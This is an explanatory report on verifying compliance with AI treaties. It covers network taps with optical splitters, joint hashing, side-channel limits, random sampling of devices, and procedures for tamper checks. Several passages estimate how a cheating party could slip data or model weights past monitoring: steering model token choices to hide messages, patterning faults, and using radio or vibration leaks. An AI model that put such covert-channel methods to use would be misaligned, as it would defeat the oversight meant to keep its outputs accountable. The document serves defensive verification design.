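Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier for warhead inspections from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, because its processor is too old and too simple to hide much. The processor, a MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit, so an examiner knows what every transistor should do. The chip also dates from the 1970s, before anyone had designed the inspection, so it is implausible that someone planted a backdoor to defeat it.

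The computer sorts about 262,000 radiation readings by energy into 12 groups and compares the totals with those from a trusted reference object. This takes two to three minutes. In 300 test measurements, it clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added.

The argument from age works only if the chip really is old. Factories still make the 6502, so an attacker could pass off an altered new one as an original. Kütt and Glaser planned to check for this with X-ray microscopy or by confirming the chip's age. They had added two new circuit boards, whose parts would need checking too.

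In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the processor with a circuit of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. The circuit fires a pulse of neutrons through the object and counts those that reach the other side.

Slower neutrons arrive later, and uranium-235 absorbs many of those that would arrive about 56 microseconds after each pulse. A capacitor charges at a steady rate after the pulse, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. The circuit counts neutrons only while the voltage corresponds to 54 to 58 microseconds. It counts again between 95 and 105 microseconds, when uranium has no such effect, and the inspector divides the first count rate by the second. Enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372, and depleted uranium, standing in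 for a fake warhead, gave 0.482. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty.

Only 15 of the parts carry the full, sensitive signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam also prevents the inspector from inferring the object's design from the ratio. But the team tested simple metal plates, not warheads, and did not work out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the high-voltage supply. They acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious part.

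Other researchers have avoided electronics. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used neutron detectors made of a superheated emulsion to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Philippe and d’Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, made passive sensors whose readings are meant to be trustworthy without encryption or a trusted chip.

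These methods could suit a simple safety device, such as a power meter or a stop circuit, but a network tap would have to process too much data. The traffic leaving a data centre with 100,000 AI chips could reach 40 gigabytes a second. Even if a 6502 could hash one byte per clock cycle, which is far faster than it can, the tap would need 40,000 of them.

### Where the doubt about electronics comes from

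In a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, Cankaya argues that rival states should give up on building a chip they both trust. According to a review he quotes, there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

His link leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016). The paper proposes a way to verify warheads that protects their secrets without electronics or software, and is not mainly a review. The researchers therefore had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of electronics.

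Some of the later support comes from the same researchers. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which shares authors with the 2016 paper, warns that the absence of backdoors in an information barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Vavrek, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, still called the authentication of inspection equipment an open problem in 2024. But Kütt and Glaser, working in Hamburg and Princeton, reached a similar conclusion about information barriers, as did Ilhan and colleagues in their survey of chip manufacturing.

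The judgement is therefore well supported, but it describes what the parties have accepted so far and does not prove that no method can exist. It is also much more convincing for a modern processor than for Kowitt and colleagues' 500-part system, which is also electronic.

### Splitting the light

Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap so that the verifier and the prover each rely on their own processor. The only parts both sides have to trust are passive, mainly optical splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If either side has doubts, it can take a splitter to a laboratory and replace it with another.

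Some header fields that the tap overwrites in each packet must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. But if one side chose the values alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose each value together. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As in Myst, only one side has to be honest: the result is random if either side picked its number at random. Both sides can watch the outgoing packets through splitters to check that the tap used the right value.

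A single hash would travel from the tap to the verifier, and later back into an audit, as follows.

1. An AI model's answers leave the data centre as a stream of packets. The tap overwrites the header fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
2. The verifier's processor hashes the contents of, say, 150 packets at a time. Suppose each packet holds one token (a word or part of a word), and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover records this and keeps the original data.
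3. The hash leaves the processor as light in a fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, which the prover compares with a hash computed from its own record of the traffic.
4. The rest of the light goes to a device that the prover controls. It converts the light into electrical bits and sends them on with its own laser and its own timing, which removes any message hidden in the colour or timing of the original light.
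5. A second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's processor, which checks that the prover's device hasn't changed the hash.
6. The hash reaches the verifier. Each side records the time of arrival for itself, since the tap sends no timestamps.
7. Months later, the verifier may pick this hash for an audit. The prover then feeds the original data into an isolated room in its own building. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer hashes the data again and reruns the AI calculation.
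8. If the three computers agree, their verdict leaves the room through another set of splitters. If they disagree, nothing leaves.

The comparison in the audit room finishes before anything is released, but the prover's check in step 3 may finish after the hash has been sent. A malicious hash processor could then replace one hash with 256 bits of stolen data, enough for an encryption key, before the prover noticed. The prover's device in step 4 could prevent this by holding each hash until the prover's own result matches it.

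Even a correctly computed hash can reveal a very short message. If each hash covers a single token, the verifier can hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, that is enough to guess a passage of nearly seven tokens (1,000<sup>7</sup> is 10<sup>21</sup>). Hashing 100 or more packets together prevents this kind of guessing.

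The verifier's main risk is that its processor sits in the prover's building. A prover who secretly replaced it could leave undeclared traffic out of the hashes, and the comparison in step 3 would not expose this because the prover carries out that comparison. The verifier therefore still needs seals, enclosures and inspections to protect its processor. It also needs a processor that it can trust before installation. Cankaya treats any chip that the relying party did not make and assemble at home as untrusted, so a state without a chip industry would have to depend on an ally.

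When Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026, nobody had built the complete device. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers had built fast hashing circuits and a filter for packet headers that ran at full speed on a programmable network switch. However, Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a filter built into circuitry, and nobody had made one.

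### When the devices disagree

Withholding a result also conveys information. Suppose the verifier's computer in the audit room has had access to a secret key. It can give a wrong verdict, which is withheld, to signal a 1, and a correct verdict to signal a 0. The verifier outside sees only whether a verdict comes out, but learns one bit each time.

Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if either side exceeds it. A strict limit greatly reduces how much information a computer could leak through its pattern of failures. Over 1,000 audits, a computer with no limit could send 1,000 bits by either passing or failing each audit. If it could fail only once, there would be 1,001 possible patterns (a failure in any one of the audits, or none), which could carry only about 10 bits. That would still be too much if the agreement allowed no leakage.

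The prover can also hide messages in hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from published failure rates that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If the prover can choose where each failure interrupts an answer of 8,000 tokens, it can send up to 13 bits per failure, or about 1,250 bits a day.

Neither side can easily tell a fault from cheating. A hash may fail to match because the prover lied, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the audit software has a bug. If the verifier excuses every mismatch, a prover can cheat and blame the equipment, but if it treats them all as violations, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

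Cankaya says a prover who can't produce the data behind a hash has failed the audit, but a calculation that doesn't reproduce the recorded answer calls for an investigation. He recommends testing the system beforehand to find out which faults are normal, and agreeing on how much more the prover must disclose at each stage of an investigation. He doesn't specify what those stages should be, and they may be harder to negotiate than the hardware.

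### The only way out of the building

The hashes are useful only if the prover can't send data out by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) lists many such routes. In published experiments, ordinary memory chips acting as radio transmitters sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15 cm concrete wall, and vibrations carried 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

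The survey proposes to limit these channels instead of trying to eliminate them. A channel's capacity in bits per second is at most

*C* = *B* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. The verifier can reduce *S* with metal enclosures and raise *N* with jammers. To hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. That is demanding but achievable for radio, since some existing enclosures weaken radio signals ten-billionfold. Sensors and surprise inspections would discourage the prover from using a stronger transmitter.

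MIRI estimates that the parts for these defences would cost less than 1 per cent of the AI hardware's price. The estimate is based on three weeks of research, not a trial, and assumes a guarded building and a prover who fears getting caught.

The defences would still let a few kilobits of data leak out each second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying an AI model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but the leak could carry 54 megabytes a day, about as much text as fifty long books. A prover would therefore be unable to move a large model this way but could still smuggle out the written results of secret research.

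A much larger channel runs through the tap itself. AI models often choose among several plausible next words, and a prover could steer those choices to encode a message. If the audit tolerates small rounding differences when it reruns a calculation, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can hide about 0.1 bits. A data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case, which assumes that every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer, is 8,000 times the 5 kilobits a second in the previous example. Closing the channel depends on rerunning calculations exactly, which Cankaya has demonstrated only for a small model.

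### One trusted chip or none?

The alternative is to keep working towards a chip that both sides can trust. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a guarantee processor with an open design that anyone could audit, housed in the same secure enclosure as the AI chip. The table gives the best case for each approach.

| | Jointly trusted processor | Separate processors and splitters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Negotiating a treaty may also take years, so a chip begun now could be ready for it | Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to deploy, using parts that factories already make |
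| Cost | One audit of the design serves every copy, and the chips need fewer guards and inspectors around them | A few devices at the edge of the building can cover 100,000 AI chips |
| Existing AI chips | Manufacturers can build it into each new generation, which will eventually replace today's chips | It works with chips already installed, whoever made them |
| Strength | It can block a forbidden calculation before it runs, and stays with the chip if someone moves it | A flaw in one side's processor doesn't give that side's rival control of both |

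The case for splitters is stronger when monitoring has to start soon or cover existing chips. If two governments wanted to monitor their largest data centres within a year, the guarantee processor would not be ready. A new AI chip takes years to develop, and a jointly trusted one would also need a way to prove that the finished silicon matches its open design, which nobody has for the most advanced chips. Nobody has worked out how to build an enclosure that a state can't open, either.

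The cost comparison is less certain. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration tap to cost less than the engineers' time. The prover would also have to store its outgoing traffic, which they estimate at no more than 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These figures leave out the yearly cost of guards, inspectors and audit rooms. An enclosed processor would probably cost more than a tap to develop, but less to monitor.

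The guarantee processor would be stronger where a treaty has to prevent violations, not just expose them. A tap can't stop a dangerous model from running, and an audit may come months after the harm. Taps also can't detect AI chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about, but a built-in licence check could still stop those chips from running. However, a single flaw in a shared design could disable the protection on every chip at once, and the side that found it first would have good reason to keep it secret.

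Separate processors are the better choice for a near-term agreement between rival states, if the prover will accept inspectors and jammers in its buildings. A guarantee processor in the prover's AI chips could still help before both sides trust it, because the verifier could compare its reports of what the chips had done with the hashes from the taps.

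## How many devices must be checked, and at which points in their life?

Optical splitters and a jointly trusted processor still require inspectors, and the most thorough inspections destroy the device. An operator can therefore dismantle only some devices and has to infer the condition of the rest. The number to dismantle depends mostly on how many altered devices an attacker would need.

### The chance of finding an altered device

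Suppose a supplier delivers *N* devices, of which *d* are altered. An inspector picks *n* at random, and the examination always recognises an altered device. The first altered device stays out of the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does, the second stays out with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The inspector fails only if all *d* stay out, so the chance of finding at least one is

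1 − (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

When *d* is small, the factors are nearly equal and the chance is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>.

If 10 of 1,000 devices are altered, inspecting 260 gives a chance of 1 − 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 95 per cent, of finding at least one of them. If the examination misses an altered device half the time, the inspector has to examine about 520 to have the same chance. If only one device is altered, inspecting 260 gives at most a 26 per cent chance of finding it.

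| Altered devices among 1,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance, if none miss | Inspections for a 95% chance, if half miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Impossible (50% at best) |
| 2 | 780 | Impossible (75% at best) |
| 5 | 450 | 900 |
| 10 | 260 | 520 |
| 50 | 60 | 115 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 |

The last column applies only if misses are random. A laboratory that can't detect altered doping will miss it in every chip, even if it examines all 1,000. But a trojan in a foundry's masks is in every chip made with them, so a laboratory that can recognise it needs to examine only one chip.

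In a very large population, the number of inspections needed depends on the share of devices that have been altered and hardly at all on the total. If 1 per cent are altered, about 300 random inspections have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether there are 100,000 devices or a million. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to traffic records and find that 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* likewise predicts that random sampling would quickly detect a violation that requires many non-compliant items.

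Nuclear inspectors base *d*, the assumed number of defective items, on how much cheating would matter. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA calculates the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. For AI hardware, the equivalent is the smallest number of altered devices that would allow a hidden training run, which could be thousands of sealed chip enclosures but may be only one network tap.

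A modest chance of detection can still deter a covert adversary. For example, a 26 per cent chance is enough if the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating. Repeated checks raise the chance further if the examination leaves devices usable. Checking a fresh sample of 260 every year for five years gives a 78 per cent chance of finding a single altered device.

### Why the choice must be random and late

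These calculations fail if the supplier or the prover can predict which devices will be sampled and keep those free of tampering, so the inspector should choose at random and only after delivery, as with chips for imaging. Sampling at the factory would also miss interdiction during shipping.

Choosing devices at random doesn't help if someone can substitute the chosen device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

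Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list submitted in advance, confirm that the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. A serial number is useful for screening, but they consider a signed reply from a powered-on chip stronger evidence.

One proposal for checking AI chips already in use is to request their return at random. An agency would name serial numbers, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that inspectors could then match the serial number, read the chip's logs, and look for physical damage to the mechanism that authenticates its firmware.

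### Buying more devices than the operator needs

Dismantling a sample is awkward when two rivals share a device, because each wants to be the last to inspect it in private.

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a solution from nuclear arms control. The host country presents several identical copies of a measuring system, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host can't know which copy will go where, so if it alters one, the inspectors may pick that one to dismantle. The inspectors can examine their copy for as long as they like, and they never have to open the one that has measured a warhead.

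A later paper by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, turns this into a full procedure. The two sides design the system together. The host inspects every copy for hidden leaks before the inspectors choose one, so it can accept whichever one they pick. The remaining copies go into storage under a joint seal as spares, and the two sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

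The method works only if the two copies stay identical after the draw, so the inspectors have to keep track of both the copy in use in the host's building and the one taken home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection moves the problem without solving it. They recommend building systems from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry, though very small ones are easier to lose track of.

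### A batch of network taps, from order to disposal

Suppose a data centre has four links to the outside world. The verifier wants three taps of different makes on each link and accepts a record only if all three match. The verifier needs 12 working taps, four of each make, but buys 48, or 16 of each make.

1. **Order.** The verifier picks three makers whose supply chains overlap as little as possible. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommends "blind buys", or anonymous purchases, so that an adversary doesn't know which items to alter. A treaty tap is hard to order anonymously, but the verifier can buy its standard chips that way and supply them to the makers. Tolk also suggests buying enough critical chips for the whole inspection regime, from one production lot where practical.
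2. **Enrol.** At each factory, staff from both sides record every tap's public key and its list of components.
3. **Seal.** Each side puts its own seal on every case and keeps its own reference photographs.
4. **Ship.** The taps travel in several consignments. The verifier compares the carrier's tracking data with the waybill and the warehouse's receiving log, as Avellar and Grunewald propose for exported chips. They caution that documents can be forged. Locating a device by timing its replies doesn't help at this stage, because a device in a crate can't reply.
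5. **Compare.** On arrival, both sides check the seals. They connect to each tap with nothing else attached, have it sign a fresh number, and compare its components with the enrolment record. They also run test traffic through it, although Tolk points out that performance tests won't reveal a "hidden switch" that makes equipment behave well only during testing.
6. **Sample and dismantle.** The prover first scans all 48 taps for anything extra. The two sides then generate random numbers together, as they do for the tap's packet headers, and use them to divide each make into four groups of four. One group goes to the verifier's laboratory, one to the prover's, one to the racks and one into a jointly sealed store. Dismantled taps never return to use.
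7. **Install.** One person from each side accompanies every tap to its rack, and nobody is ever alone with one. Random numbers also decide which link each tap serves.
8. **Re-check.** Inspectors compare the seals and keys with the records every week. Every three months, they withdraw one randomly chosen tap for a closer examination.
9. **Replace.** A spare from the sealed store takes the place of any tap that fails or leaves for examination.
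10. **Retire.** Both sides watch as staff erase the tap's key and destroy its chips, then remove its public key from the list of accepted devices.

| Step | Claim it supports | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Soundness | The makers, not to collude with one another |
| Enrol | Identity | The staff who attend, and the maker for what is inside |
| Seal | Integrity | Each side relies on its own seals and photographs |
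| Ship | Integrity | The carriers, as little as possible |
| Compare | Identity and integrity | Each side relies on its own records |
| Sample and dismantle | Soundness | Each side relies on its own laboratory |
| Install | Identity and integrity | At least one of the two people present |
| Re-check | Integrity | Each side's inspectors |
| Replace | All three, carried over from the store | Whoever guards the joint seal |
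| Retire | Identity of the remaining taps | At least one of the two witnesses |

If an attacker secretly alters one tap of each of the three makes to help the prover, the chance that at least one altered tap reaches the verifier's laboratory is 1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 58 per cent. To get false records accepted, the attacker needs all three altered taps on the same link. Each has a one in four chance of being installed, and the second and third each have a one in four chance of being on the same link as the first, so the plan works about once in 1,000 attempts.

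Altering more taps improves the attacker's odds but makes discovery more likely. If half of the 16 taps of one make are altered, a laboratory that dismantles four has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one altered tap. The attacker's best plan is therefore an alteration that the laboratory can't recognise, and buying more taps doesn't protect against that.

Sampling protects the prover less. One tap with a hidden transmitter might be enough for a spy, and the prover's laboratory has only a 25 per cent chance of receiving that tap. The prover must therefore rely more on scanning every tap and checking everything that leaves it. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers also oversee how the devices are made and assembled.

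### What the procedure would cost

The extra hardware is cheap. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* puts the cost of a device that processes more than 800 gigabits a second at a couple of thousand dollars. At $2,000 each, the 36 taps not initially installed in a rack would cost $72,000. The chips in a 100,000-chip AI data centre would cost about $3 billion, at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume. Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

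Laboratory work would probably cost much more than the taps. A chip can have up to 100 layers, and removing and photographing them one at a time is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. This saves time, but one complete set of images could use up 100 chips, so the verifier should buy loose chips from the same lot as well as finished taps.

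Organising the checks may be harder than funding them. Ansari considers physical inspection of data centres feasible now, but cites a framework for auditing AI that puts destructive testing of hardware samples in its highest level of assurance, which it describes as not yet feasible. MacArthur and colleagues admit that how to carry out random selection in practice is poorly understood, and that it becomes cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes.

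### The gap between the check and the use

Dismantling a tap in the laboratory provides evidence about the installed taps only up to the moment of the draw. If someone alters a tap in storage the next day, the laboratory's result is still correct but no longer applies to that tap. The verifier can reduce this risk by installing the taps soon after the draw and repeating the seal and key checks at the rack, just before connecting the cable.

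Tracking a device in somebody else's building requires people as well as seals. Baker and colleagues write that host representatives accompany nuclear inspectors continuously, which reassures the host. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another, so that bribing one isn't enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that the second records anyone who interferes with the first.

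Tolk says that inspectors can't take equipment away for random examination after it has measured a sensitive item, because it may have stored secrets. The same problem applies to a tap that has handled the prover's traffic. Designers can reduce it by following a principle on MacArthur and colleagues' list, that no component should retain sensitive information when the power is off. If the prover still refuses to let a used tap leave, both sides will have to dismantle it on site, with whatever equipment they can bring.

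Withdrawing one of the 12 taps each quarter gives a single altered tap a 65 per cent chance of being chosen within three years. The spare has to be running before the old tap comes out, or the prover could use the interruption to send data that no tap of that make records.

### Repairs and updates

Every repair is a new opportunity to install an altered part. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would make about 450 replacements a year, or more than one a day. Inspectors couldn't dismantle a sample for each replacement, but they could keep a sealed stock of replacement chips from batches already sampled.

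With only 12 taps, the verifier can forbid repairs. A faulty tap is replaced with a spare and dismantled. The ban also leaves technicians no excuse to open a case.

A firmware update can alter every tap of one make at once without breaking a seal. The company that designed a chip normally has the authority to sign its updates. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could abuse that authority, and they recommend a way to revoke the designer's key. A simple rule would be that taps accept an update only if both the prover and the verifier have signed it.

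After the update, the verifier must confirm that the taps are running the approved version. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides simulate a correct start-up together to create the reference measurements, so that neither has to accept the designer's values. However, the firmware helps measure itself, so a malicious version could report the right result. The verifier can guard against this by updating the spares at the same time, picking one at random and reading its memory chip directly in a laboratory.

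Cankaya's preferred tap avoids the problem because nobody can reprogram its logic. But correcting a mistake would mean replacing the taps and repeating the whole procedure from the first order.

### What to do when a check fails

Most failed checks will be false alarms. If inspectors check 12 taps every week and one check in 200 fails for a harmless reason, they will see about three false alarms a year. A cheating prover can take advantage of this by calling each broken seal an accident, as it can with mismatched hashes.

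Assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes have erred in both directions. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the IAEA's early focus on mechanical checks of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Cankaya cites the later, overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

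Counting the alarms makes denial harder. If alarms average three a year, eight or more would occur by chance only about one year in 70. The two sides could agree beforehand that an eighth alarm leads to a full investigation, however innocent each one looks. But a patient attacker could stay below the limit, so every alarm needs a consequence that doesn't depend on proving guilt.

The sealed spares let inspectors replace a tap whenever it fails a check. The verifier then accepts the link's recent records only if the other two taps agree and pass their own checks. Replacement has almost no effect on an honest prover, but it deprives a dishonest one of the altered tap. At three alarms a year, the 12 spares would last about four years, or less with quarterly withdrawals, after which the verifier would need a new batch.

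The two sides could agree on these stages for an investigation:

1. Both sides repeat the failed check immediately, using a second method. If a seal looks wrong, for example, they also check the tap's key and components.
2. They install a spare and put the suspect tap under joint seal.
3. They dismantle the suspect tap together and compare it with one from the store.
4. If they find an alteration, they examine every other tap of that make, and the prover supplies the original traffic for a much larger sample of hashes.
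5. If they still disagree about the cause, a third party chosen in advance reviews the evidence before either government accuses the other.

A suspect tap has to be replaced before the parties argue about who is to blame, because otherwise a prover could keep an altered tap running by prolonging the dispute. Each later stage needs a deadline for the same reason. Avellar and Grunewald treat the late return of a chip as grounds for further investigation or an on-site audit, and the same rule could apply to a prover who delays access to a suspect tap.
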